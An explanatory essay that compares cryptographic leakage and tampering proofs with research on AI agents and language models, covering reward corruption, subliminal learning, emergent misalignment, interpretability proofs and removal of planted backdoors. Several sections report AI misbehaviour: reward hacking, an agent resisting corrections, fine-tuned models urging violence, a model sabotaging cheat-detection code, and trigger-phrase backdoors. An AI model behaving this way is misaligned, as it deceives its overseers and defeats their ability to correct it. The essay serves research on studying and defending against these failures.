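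A smart card doesn't change its program because somebody is probing it, so its designer can specify the leakage function and the algorithm separately. A learning agent, however, may adapt to the tampering function, and the same override can produce a harmless policy or a deceptive one. Nothing in the cryptographers' model corresponds to this adaptation. *Discovering Agents* (2022), which treats the same problem using causal diagrams, adds that an agent generally does worse if it ignores what it knows about how its decisions might be overridden. An agent that ignores this is easier to control, but it is further from the ideal if the ideal is to maximize reward.

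### When the reward is wrong

The input channel can fail too. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) add a corruption function *C* to the decision process. In a state *s* with true reward *r*, the agent observes *C*_s(*r*). In one of their examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum reward. They measure an agent's regret, which is how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knew the truth from the start.

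If the reward can be corrupted in any way whatsoever, no agent can do well in every possible world. Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 for showering and 0 for baking cakes. The sensor may be right, or it may be inverted, so that the true reward is 0 for showering and 1 for baking. The robot can't tell which of these worlds it is in. If it spends a fraction *f* of its time in the shower, it earns *f* per step in the first world and 1 − *f* in the second, so in at least one of them it loses at least half of what it could have earned. Everitt and colleagues prove a general "no free lunch" theorem that the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy. Non-malleable codes have a similar limitation, since no code resists every tampering function.

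Everitt and colleagues limit the number of corrupt states to *q*. They don't assume that the observed reward is always within some small ε of the true reward, because this fails in all their examples. In the shower example, the observed reward is at its maximum when the true reward is close to zero. Ishai and colleagues similarly limited the number of places that needles could probe, so a few places are fully exposed and the rest are not exposed.

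Even this limit doesn't protect an agent that optimizes. Everitt and colleagues construct a set of worlds with *n* states, at most two of them corrupt, in which the average regret per step approaches

$$1 - \frac{1}{n}$$

when the largest possible reward is 1. With 2,000 states, the agent loses 99.95% of the reward. This happens because the agent ends up in whichever state looks best, and in some world of the set that state is corrupt. An agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward does just as badly, because it has no way to learn which states are corrupt.

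A quantilizer does much better. In this version, it explores all the states and then picks one at random from those with an observed reward above some threshold. With the best threshold, its average regret is at most

$$1 - \left(1 - \sqrt{q/n}\right)^2$$

For two corrupt states out of 2,000, the threshold is about 0.968, and at least about 63 states lie above it. The agent lands in a corrupt state with probability at most 3.2% and otherwise earns at least 0.968 per step, so its regret is at most about 0.06. The 3.2% agrees with the bound for adversarial advice. A state picked at random from all 2,000 has a 0.1% chance of being corrupt, and picking from the top 63 instead corresponds to five bits of advice, which raises that chance by a factor of about 32.

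The theorem assumes that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that high rewards are plentiful. Everitt and colleagues give a version for other environments, but its bound may be much weaker, and they call the agent unsuitable for practical use. What the agent randomizes over also matters, because if nearly every action leads to the shower, an agent that picks random actions will spend most of its time there.

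Better information can remove the problem. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot learns the reward of the shower only by standing in it. Suppose it can also ask a person in the kitchen about showers. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn all the true rewards if it can observe each one either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2*q* different states. In the second case, at most *q* of the observations are wrong, so the majority is right. The result requires the corruption to depend on where the agent is and not on what it is asking about, so it doesn't cover a supervisor who is mistaken about showers and would give the same wrong answer in every room.

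### Is there a channel at all?

Both models start with a channel and let something interfere with it. *Humans Are Embedded Agents Too* argues that people have no such channel, so being uncertain about where it is doesn't help. A commenter replied that one can always create a channel, but not a tamper-proof one. If the commenter is right, *P*_A and *C* are the right kind of model, and the remaining task is to find realistic limits for them.

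I think the commenter is right about part of the problem.

If a designer defines the robot's outputs as the commands to its motors, *P*_A covers everything that can happen to those commands. But *P*_A can only replace one action on the designer's list with another, so it can't describe an effect that isn't on the list, such as the heat from the robot's processor. A software agent that finds a way past its network filter also acts through a channel its developers left off the list.

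The candidate definition counts such cases, because its harmful event *H* can be anything in the world. But the bound fails for every λ if the ideal agent has no action that could cause *H*. Before the bound could hold, someone would have to add the new channel to the ideal agent. Micali and Reyzin avoided this problem by applying the leakage function to everything measurable inside the machine, whether or not the designer had thought of it as output.

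### Agents that the world can rewrite

An agent made of ordinary parts can have its program changed by a falling rock or a repairman. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau modelled this in 2011 with an agent similar to AIXI. The agent's program is part of the environment, and the environment can read and overwrite it. Reading the program is leakage and overwriting it is tampering, so in this respect the model is close to those used in cryptography.

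Ring and Orseau also gave the agent a "delusion box" that lets it set its own observations to anything. An agent that seeks reward uses the box to show itself the maximum reward forever. After that, only a change to its program could reduce the reward, so the agent behaves exactly like one that aims only to keep its program intact. Of the four kinds of agent they compared, only the knowledge-seeking agent behaved entirely as expected, because it can't learn anything about the world from the box.

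This result describes behaviour but doesn't bound anything. It also suggests that treating every change to an agent as tampering is dangerous, because that would include corrections to the agent's program, and a designer may not want an agent that resists the people making them.

In 2012, Orseau and Ring removed the last distinction between the agent and its world. Their best agent is roughly

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{|\pi| \le \ell} E\Big[\sum_t \gamma_t u_t \;\Big|\; \text{the world starts with } \pi \text{ in it}\Big]$$

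where ℓ is the greatest permitted length of the program in bits, *u*_t is the value that the designers put on everything that has happened up to time *t*, and γ_t is the weight of that moment. After the first step, the world itself computes what the program does and what becomes of it. The program needn't survive, as long as it leads to a valuable history.

The 2011 version is more useful for a leakage-style theorem. In the 2012 version, the ideal agent is already a physical program that the world can change, so there is no separate ideal to compare the implementation with. Neither version limits how the world can rewrite the program, so both allow a world that erases every program at the first step, where all programs score the same.

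The cryptographers' work suggests what a limit might look like. Suppose the agent keeps 2*t* + 1 copies of its program and regularly compares them, restoring the majority version. If the world can alter at most *t* copies between comparisons, the program survives indefinitely, even if the world eventually alters every copy. The comparison routine can also break, so it needs protection too. *Private Circuits II* deals with the corresponding problem by spreading its self-destruct mechanism across the whole circuit. I don't see anything here that a tampering model couldn't describe, though a realistic limit on the damage may be hard to find.

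### Smaller than the world

An agent's ignorance of its world also has a size in bits, under one condition. Suppose a Bayesian agent starts with a list of possible worlds and gives the true one a weight of 2^(−λ). The agent's probability for an event is a weighted average over the list, so it is at least 2^(−λ) times the event's true probability. In other words,

$$\Pr[\text{event}] \le 2^{\lambda} \, \Pr{}_{\text{agent}}[\text{event}]$$

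which has the same form as the candidate definition. If λ is 10 and the agent gives some disaster a probability of 10⁻⁹ at the start, the true probability is at most about 10⁻⁶. For AIXI, λ is roughly the length of the shortest program that computes the world.

The true world must be on the list, a condition that game theorists call a grain of truth. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this condition fails when the agent is much smaller than its world. The true world then has a weight of zero, and no finite λ is sufficient.

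Infra-Bayesianism, a theory by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, allows hypotheses that describe only part of the world. For example, an agent might face a sequence of bits in which every even-numbered bit is 0, while the odd-numbered ones come from a program far too large for its memory. It can bet a dollar on each bit or pass. An ordinary Bayesian agent needs hypotheses that assign probabilities to all the bits, and every hypothesis it can store may be wrong. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, here all those in which the even-numbered bits are 0. The agent chooses the action with the best expected result under the least favourable distribution in the set. It therefore bets only on the even-numbered bits and wins a dollar on each, whatever the program does.

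This resembles a leakage theorem, in that the agent is guaranteed a certain result whatever an adversary does within a stated limit. But the limit applies to what the agent knows, not to how well a device runs the agent's program. It seems better to say that Kosoy and Appel have replaced the ideal with one that a small agent could meet than to measure the agent against a bettor who knows every bit. No program that fits into the agent's memory could be that bettor, so counting the dollars the agent fails to win by comparison wouldn't help an engineer tell whether a particular machine is working properly.

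### The five-dollar bill

Self-reference can make an agent go wrong even if its hardware is perfect. In an example that Demski and Garrabrant discuss, an agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own program and the rules of its world. The program looks for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the five I get *x*, and if I take the ten I get *y*", with *x* greater than *y*. If it finds one, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten.

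One would expect it to take the ten. But if the search is long enough, it takes the five:

1. Let *S* be the statement "if the agent takes the five it gets 5, and if it takes the ten it gets 0".
2. Suppose *S* has a proof. Then the agent finds it and takes the five.
3. That makes *S* true. The first half is correct, and the second half counts as true because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition is always true.
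4. So the agent can prove that if *S* has a proof, then *S* is true. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, it follows that *S* has a proof.
5. The agent finds that proof and takes the five.

A device that runs this program without error still takes the wrong bill, even though it departs from the program by zero bits. The problem remains if the agent uses probabilities instead of proofs. An agent that is certain it won't take the ten gives that action a probability of zero, so the expected value of taking it is 0/0, which is undefined.

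Meulemans and colleagues define an agent that predicts its own actions along with everything else. Its hypotheses are "universes" that contain the agent. If the true universe is among them, the agent's predictions converge to the truth, and in a game with other such agents, each ends up with a policy close to the best response to its own beliefs. An agent may still have wrong beliefs about actions it never takes, because its experience doesn't test those beliefs.

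It is hard to get the true universe onto the list because two agents that predict each other must also predict each other's predictions. Meulemans and colleagues use a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that may consult it. Suppose a program asks whether it will output 1 more than half the time, then does the opposite of what the answer predicts. Any fixed answer would be wrong. The oracle instead answers yes or no with equal probability, so the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, and in that case either answer is allowed.

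They also prove that in their universal version, which favours simple universes, the agent's policy and its environment always share some information from the start, because a universe that contains similar agents takes fewer bits to describe. This conflicts with the cryptographic assumption that a secret key is independent of everything outside the device until something leaks. The shared information is in the agent's beliefs and doesn't come from a measurement, so there is no leakage function to limit.

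Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism (2021) goes further by removing the input and output channels. Its hypotheses cover both the physical world and the outputs of programs. From these, one can derive which programs the physical world is running and whether the agent's own program is one of them. The agent's preferences concern which programs run and what they output, rather than its sensor readings. As Kosoy acknowledges, this has the odd consequence that, in the original theory, the agent can never prefer that a program not run, even one that simulates somebody in pain.

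These theories propose what the ideal agent is, and they disagree with other proposals about what it should do, for example in the prisoner's dilemma between identical copies. If one ideal agent always cooperates and another always defects, the difference between them can't be expressed as a number of bits, and an engineer could implement either one perfectly. I therefore don't think self-reference is a deviation we can bound. Theorists have to choose an ideal agent before anyone can measure how far a machine departs from it.

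### Testing locality on a language model

Even with the ideal settled, the cryptographers' method needs assumptions about the hardware. One is Micali and Reyzin's axiom of locality, that a component leaks in the same way whatever runs before or after it. Developers need a similar assumption when they test an AI system on its own and then put it on a busy server. They can check this assumption with a language model set to "temperature zero", which always picks the highest-scoring next token (a word or part of a word), so the same prompt should always give the same answer.

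A language model often doesn't give the same answer to the same prompt, even at temperature zero. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent an open model one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at this setting. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one came up only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

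Other users' requests can change the model's output. Computers round numbers, so the order of addition matters. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. This changes the tokens' scores very slightly. If two tokens are almost tied, the change can determine which one is chosen, and the model then continues from a different text. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the computation can be deterministic for a given batch and still depend on which batch a request lands in.

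Earlier requests can also affect an answer. To save time, a server may keep its work on the beginning of one prompt and reuse it when another prompt begins the same way. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) reports that even when every request ran alone, the answers could differ depending on whether the server reused stored work, and that storing numbers with fewer bits made this worse. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, changing the number or version of the processors can also significantly change a model's responses, as one would expect from Micali and Reyzin's second axiom.

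The candidate definition can't measure this at temperature zero, when the ideal model makes no random choices. It works better when the model picks tokens at random according to their scores, as it usually does. Suppose the other requests change every score by at most 0.01. At the standard temperature of 1, no token becomes more than *e*^0.02 times as likely, an increase of about 0.03 bits. Over an answer of 1,000 tokens, the increases could add up to 29 bits if all the changes went in the same direction. Rounding errors probably don't do that, but a worst-case bound has to allow for it.

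Engineers can restore locality, but answers then take longer to produce. Software written by He and colleagues adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. In their speed test, the time rose from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar option for SGLang, a program for serving language models. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that if a single request in a batch needs a reproducible answer, the whole batch has to use the slower software, which delays other users' requests too. In one test, this reduced the server's output by 56%.

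*CoRun* (2026) describes a faster method, which pads batches so that the server controls the shape of each computation. Its formal contract guarantees that a request's internal state and chosen tokens don't depend on the other requests in the batch, the request's position there, or the order in which requests arrive. The proof proceeds through the answer one token at a time. In tests on three large models, the server processed 15% to 324% more than with software like He's. The contract gives developers the locality they need for the model's answers, but it doesn't cover response time, the side channel Kocher used.

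## Can training artifacts be bounded?

Researchers can bound training artifacts in very small networks and in tasks whose correct answers follow a simple known rule. Nobody has a comparable bound for a large language model. Such a bound would require an ideal that the model deviates from, a measure of the deviation, and evidence that the deviation is small.

The ideal is easiest to state for fine-tuning, where developers train a finished model further for a narrow purpose. The model should learn the new task and otherwise behave as before, so any other change is an artifact. Artifacts could be treated like the independent noise in proofs about masked circuits if they were small and unrelated to each other, but several experiments since 2025 have found large changes with a common direction.

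### Owls in the numbers

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls, and then had this "teacher" continue lists of random numbers. They threw out every answer that contained anything except numbers, and fine-tuned a second copy of the model, the "student", on 10,000 of the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and over 60% after.

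Cloud and colleagues also used a teacher that tended to give harmful answers. Its students gave harmful answers to almost 10% of neutral questions, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the training data. Students of ordinary teachers did so less than 1% of the time.

They also proved a theorem that helps to explain this. Suppose the teacher and the student start with the same parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the teacher's parameters have since moved by a small amount Δ. For any input, the teacher's output has then changed by about *J*Δ, where the matrix *J* describes how the output depends on each parameter. A student that learns to copy this output moves in the direction *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The part of its movement that lies along Δ is proportional to

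$$\Delta^{T} J^{T} J \Delta = \|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

Because a square can't be negative, the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. An independent error would push it away half the time. The theorem covers only one small step of training on the teacher's exact output probabilities, whereas the owl students were trained only on the numbers.

Later work found the same kind of constant push in real training runs. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers called activations, and adding a fixed list to them, a steering vector, can shift its behaviour. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that telling a teacher model to love cats has nearly the same effect as adding one steering vector, and that fine-tuning a student model on numbers the teacher wrote gives the student a similar vector. Removing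 the vector from the teacher while it wrote those numbers stopped almost all of the preference from reaching the student. Undoing the change along the student's own vector removed more than half of the student's preference.

The push from a single example is small but consistent. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) describes the result as drift that accumulates in the student. For illustration, suppose every example moves the student 0.05 units towards loving cats, plus one unit randomly towards or away from it. After 10,000 examples, the constant part adds up to 500 units and the random part typically to about 100. An attacker who averages many readings of a faintly leaking bit relies on the same arithmetic.

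A single vector doesn't explain the whole effect. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), training on a teacher's unrelated outputs raised a student's letter-counting accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%, while the best steering vector reached only 48.8%. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) also reports structure in which traits a student picks up. Teachers pass on traits similar to their own as well, which independent noise would not favour, and a related trait can even gain more than the teacher's.

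### How fragile is the effect?

Some researchers think subliminal learning depends on incidental details of training. Many developers fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters unchanged and learns a correction to them. A setting called the rank limits how complicated the correction can be. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the parameters.

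The result also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. In one test, the original model named the wolf 8.9% of the time. A student trained with a prompt that called it ChatGPT named the wolf 97.9% of the time under that prompt, but only 0.9% of the time under a prompt that called it Qwen. A tester who used only the second prompt would have concluded that training had made the model less likely to name the wolf.

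One explanation, from *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), compares the effect to noise by treating the teacher as essentially a random network while it writes the numbers. The noise can still be harmful because the student contains the same random network and can decode it, much as anyone who has the mask can recover a masked key.

If that were the whole explanation, a student with different starting parameters should learn nothing. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this on small models from two families, Pythia and OLMo. They counted how many students ended up with a stronger preference than every student in a control group:

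| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those, in percentage points | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Same starting parameters, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

Transfer between different models was usually weak but occasionally very strong, so a limit based on the typical case would not cover the gain of 61 points. Tang and colleagues also found transfer in a small Pythia model when they trained all its parameters, which Nief and colleagues had not found in larger models.

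Such a signal is hard to remove by inspecting the data. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with independent random draws that matched only how often the teacher had used each number. This preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo models. Inspecting the student may work better. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) uses the change in a student's parameters to identify the traits it has acquired, without access to the training data.

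### Narrow lessons with wide effects

The owl experiments deliberately gave the teacher a trait, but training can also produce traits that nobody intended. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws and doesn't mention them. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, for instance recommending violence or saying that AI should enslave people. The original model gave no such answers.

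A control experiment trained a model on equally insecure code, but the user in each example said they needed it for a security class. That model stayed well behaved. The insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the change, which depended on what the code implied about the assistant.

The effect was weaker on a broader set of questions and in the open models that Betley and colleagues tried, and some of those models' answers were incoherent. But later in 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced a cleaner version by training on bad medical advice and similar data. Their models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, almost all their answers were coherent, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters. They also found a direction in one model's activations that they could remove from other models to make them less misaligned, including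 models trained on different bad advice. OpenAI researchers found a similar internal feature, and reported that training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour. So the change is large, but it seems simple enough to measure and reverse once someone has noticed it.

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which used training closer to a developer's normal practice. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks that they knew were vulnerable to such cheating. At the point in training when the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that no test had rewarded. When they asked it to work on code for detecting cheats, it tried to sabotage that code in 12% of cases.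 Ordinary safety training on conversations improved its behaviour in conversations, but not in tasks where it acted on its own.

One remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated almost every time, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%. As with the security class, two models could deviate equally on the training task and very differently elsewhere. This makes it hard to use a deviation measured on one task as a limit for all tasks. The study is also limited because the researchers supplied the hints and chose tasks that were easy to cheat on.

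### How many bits is that?

The candidate definition of an agent within λ bits of its ideal gives a rough way to compare these results, if the original model serves as the ideal for everything outside the training task. An increase from 12% to 60% in how often the model names the owl requires λ to be at least log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. For the insecure-code model, the bound depends on how often the original gives misaligned answers. If it does so once in a thousand answers, an increase to 20% requires λ to be at least 7.6 bits, and a lower original rate requires a larger λ.

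These are only lower limits on λ, but a safety guarantee needs an upper limit. Betley and colleagues showed why more testing may not supply one. They trained another model to write insecure code only when a particular phrase appeared in the prompt. On their eight questions, it gave misaligned answers less than 0.1% of the time without the phrase and about half the time with it. A tester who didn't know the phrase would have taken it for a nearly perfect copy of the original, even though the true λ was at least nine bits.

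Engineers who estimate the noise on a chip at least have a physical reason to expect that thousands of transistors won't all behave in a coordinated way. We know of no similar reason for training artifacts, and in these experiments many different answers changed together. Setting an upper limit on the artifacts would require looking inside the network.

### Does the network run the algorithm?

One way to look inside a network is to write down an algorithm, which serves as the ideal agent, and check whether the network carries it out. Causal abstraction, which Atticus Geiger and others developed for neural networks, makes this measurable by testing whether changing a step inside the network has the same effect as changing the corresponding step in the algorithm.

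For example, suppose a network receives four values *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and has to say whether the statements "*a* equals *b*" and "*c* equals *d*" are both true or both false. A natural algorithm computes the truth of each statement and then compares the two:

1. Run the algorithm on (3, 3, 5, 7). The first statement is true and the second is false, so it answers no.
2. Run it on (1, 2, 4, 4), where the first statement is false.
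3. Go back to the first run and replace the truth of the first statement with the value from the second run. Both statements now count as false, so the answer changes to yes.
4. Do the same in the network. Find the part of its activations that seems to represent the first statement, copy it from the second run into the first, and see whether the network now answers yes.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps for which the network and the algorithm agree. Agreement on every possible swap would be strong evidence that the network works like the algorithm. In practice, researchers test a random sample of swaps, so a behaviour that appears once in a million inputs barely affects the score. The KL divergence has the same weakness as a measure of deviation.

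Finding the right part of the activations is harder. Networks rarely store one fact in one neuron, so researchers first apply an alignment map, a reversible function that rearranges the activations into separate variables. They train the map to make the swaps succeed. They usually allow only linear maps, which rotate or reflect the list of activations.

The definition doesn't require the map to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if any reversible map is allowed, **every network that solves a task implements every algorithm for that task**. The theorem makes five assumptions:

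- The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as all texts can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network gives the right answers.

Under the first two assumptions, the input can be identified from the activations, so a map can run the algorithm itself and label the result as a variable. Under the third, the map can respond to a swap by outputting activations that make the rest of the network produce the output the algorithm would give. Because the map can work like an enormous lookup table, a perfect score doesn't show that the network computes anything the way the algorithm does.

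Real training procedures can find such a map. Sutter and colleagues tested this on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, using sentences like "Anna and Ben found a key. Ben gave it to", which a model should continue with "Anna". Non-linear maps got perfect scores even on models with random parameters, which had learned nothing. The largest model began to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps, but a sufficiently complicated map scored nearly 100% at every stage of training. The scores of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy, though they were sometimes higher.

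A sufficiently powerful alignment map performs the computation it is supposed to find. Cryptographers had a similar problem with leakage functions that were powerful enough to run a cipher forward, and they solved it by restricting the functions.

The obvious restriction for networks is to allow only linear maps, but the evidence for it is mixed. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that researchers had found clearly non-linear representations in small networks trained to repeat sequences, but no known case in which a pretrained large language model stores a causal variable non-linearly. This covers only the cases people have examined, and a restriction to linear maps would miss any exceptions.

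Another possible restriction is to require that a map work on new data. When Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, it scored poorly. A map that had found the model's real mechanism should have worked with the new names. But many of their other maps did work on unseen examples, even when the network was random, so passing such a test doesn't prove that a map has found a real mechanism.

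*A perspective on AI safety*, a short essay on a personal website, suggests stating stable observations about models as explicit assumptions. One can then prove that a defence works under them and have attackers try to break it. If they succeed, it should be easier to find out whether the defence or an assumption was wrong. Linearity could be such an assumption, much as simulatable leakage was for chips. For the resulting theorem to apply, someone would still have to show that the unexplained part of the network is small.

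### Proofs about every input

Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues tried to do this rigorously in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained 151 small networks to output the largest of a few numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63, a network has 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million. One can prove how accurate it is by running it on all of them, but a language model has far too many possible inputs for that.

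A shorter proof needs some understanding of the network. These networks attend most to the largest number and copy whatever they attend to. If a calculation on the parameters shows that a 50 always gets much more attention than any number up to 40, the proof can treat all the inputs that contain a 50 and three such numbers as a single case. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies of different lengths. Each guaranteed a minimum accuracy, and the shorter proofs generally guaranteed a lower minimum. For proofs of a given length, a more faithful explanation of the network gave a higher minimum.

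This has everything a bound requires. The task defines the ideal, the share of wrong answers measures the deviation from it, and a proof covering every input provides the evidence.

The difficulty comes from the part of the network that the explanation leaves out. A proof typically splits a matrix of parameters into a simple part, such as "copy what you attend to", and a remainder that looks like noise. To keep the proof short, one bounds only the size of the remainder's entries and assumes they combine in the worst possible way.

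Suppose the remainder in each layer is a 100-by-100 matrix whose entries are all 0.01 or −0.01, with no pattern in the signs. When a signal with entries of size 1 passes through a layer's remainder, each new entry is a sum of 100 terms of size 0.01. The terms mostly cancel, so the sum is typically about 0.1, but a bound based only on the size of the entries has to be 1. After three layers, the typical error is about 0.001 and the bound is still 1, a thousand times the typical error. After six layers, the bound is a million times the typical error.

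Gross and colleagues called this the problem of compounding structureless errors and considered it a key obstacle for larger models. Multiplying the matrices out exactly would avoid it, but the proof would then lose much of its advantage over running the network on every input.

Proofs about masked circuits also deal with noise, but they avoid this problem because the designer assumes that the noise on different wires is random and independent, so it usually cancels. The parameters of a trained network are fixed numbers. Even if they look random, they aren't guaranteed to cancel for every input, and an adversary could search for one where they don't.

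Later proofs covered somewhat harder tasks. Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues studied networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Their explanation led to a proof that ran three times as fast as checking every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of their networks. Chun Hei Yip and colleagues studied networks that add numbers modulo a fixed number, and bounded the output of a whole layer by treating its many neurons as an approximation to an integral. All these networks are tiny compared with a language model and perform tasks for which one can write down the correct answer.

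Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed a weaker standard in 2022. Their heuristic arguments treat quantities as independent until somebody points out a connection between them. Someone using one could assume that the errors in the example cancel, and so estimate a total of 0.001. That estimate is most likely to be wrong when an unnoticed artifact makes the errors point the same way, as the examples in subliminal learning do.

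### Removing a deviation without finding it

Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can in some cases plant deviations that no efficient test will detect. Checking is therefore also limited in principle, since no efficient test can work for every model. Ordinary training artifacts may well be easier to find, because nobody plants them deliberately.

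A user may not need to find the deviation. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare their approach to washing one's hands, which removes germs without anyone having to see them. Their method asks the suspect model random questions and uses its answers to work out the answer to the real question.

Suppose the correct answer to an input *x* between 0 and 10 is 3*x* + 2. The user knows that the right rule is a straight line, but not which one. A model gives nearly correct answers almost everywhere, but at *x* = 4 it answers 100. The user wants the answer for 4 and proceeds as follows:

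1. Pick two random inputs, say 6 and 9, and ask the model about those. It answers 20 and 29.
2. Draw a line through the two answers. Its slope is 3, so at 4 it gives 14, which is correct.
3. Repeat this with other random inputs and take the median, in case some of them also happen to get a bad answer.

The user never finds out whether the model's answer for 4 was wrong. Kocher's blinding relied on a similar trick.

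With many inputs, such as the hundreds of measurements in a medical record, the user picks two random points that lie on a line with the point of interest. Each point must individually be uniformly distributed over all possible combinations of inputs. Otherwise, someone who knew the point of interest could corrupt the model where the user was likely to query it. The number of queries doesn't grow with the number of inputs, whereas learning the rule from scratch takes at least about as many examples as there are inputs.

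The method magnifies small errors. If there are *n* inputs and the user wants answers within δ, the model must be accurate to within δ/(20*n*) on most questions. With 1,000 inputs and δ = 0.1, that is 0.000005. An improved version works with a less accurate model and has no systematic bias, provided the errors in the true data are random rather than malicious.

A second method cleans the whole model at once. It applies to rules with inputs of 1 or −1, and relies on the fact that any such rule is a weighted sum of products of inputs. The majority vote of three inputs, for example, is

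$$\tfrac12 x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2 + \tfrac12 x_3 - \tfrac12 x_1x_2x_3$$

and every other product has a weight of zero. Suppose a model is supposed to compute this majority from 100 inputs, 97 of which are irrelevant, and gives wrong answers at most 0.17% of the time. Goldwasser and colleagues show that such a small error rate can't change any weight by more than 1/6. The four real weights therefore still have a size of at least 1/3 in the faulty model, and all the others are at most 1/6.

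The user lists the products with a weight of at least 1/4, using an algorithm by Goldreich and Levin that finds them without going through all 2¹⁰⁰ products. The list is the same whatever the model's errors were, planted or not. The user then throws away the model's weights and estimates new ones from fresh data. Any other model that was accurate enough would have led to almost exactly the same result, so whoever made the first model has practically no influence on it.

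This turns a limit on the *average* deviation into one that holds for *every* input, which the tests on fine-tuned models couldn't provide. It covers errors from any source, including accidents of training, as long as the model is accurate on average, and the user can check this with a modest number of examples.

The assumptions are about the task. Inputs must be uniformly distributed, and the right answers must be close to a linear rule, a polynomial of low degree, or a sum whose non-zero weights are all fairly large. The attacker may control the model but not the data. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because if the correct answers were random and unrelated to each other, the user could learn nothing about the answer to one question from the model's answers to others. Goldwasser and colleagues show that in such a case cleaning a model is no easier than learning the task again.

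The required accuracy can also be very high. For rules that depend on only about log₂ *n* of their *n* inputs, a model can be cleaned efficiently, while computer scientists conjecture that the rule can't be learned efficiently from random examples. But with 1,024 inputs, the proof applies only if the suspect model makes at most about one mistake in 38 million.

Users of a language model cannot currently apply either method, because nobody knows a suitable description of good answers to arbitrary questions. One of them might suit a narrower system, such as one that calculates a drug dose from a formula known to be nearly linear, if its inputs were spread evenly enough. *Information Theory and Cryptography*, a research agenda of the UK's AI Security Institute, lists as open problems when such defences are possible in general and whether further training removes planted deviations.

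## Are security proofs a good model for a theory of agents?

Cryptographers disagree about how much a security proof is worth. Koblitz and Menezes (2007), in *Another look at "provable security"*, argued that the theorem-and-proof style of mathematics often has limited relevance to their field and leads to confusing and misleading papers. Goldreich (2006) replied to an advance version in *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, calling this view "utterly wrong".

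Goldreich argues that designers of cryptographic systems should assume nothing about an attacker except a limit on computing power, and should prove that the system meets a precisely defined goal against every attacker within that limit. In most fields, designers can rely on what they know about normal conditions. But an attacker sees the finished system and looks for conditions its designer didn't think of, so the designer's intuition about likely attacks is worth little.

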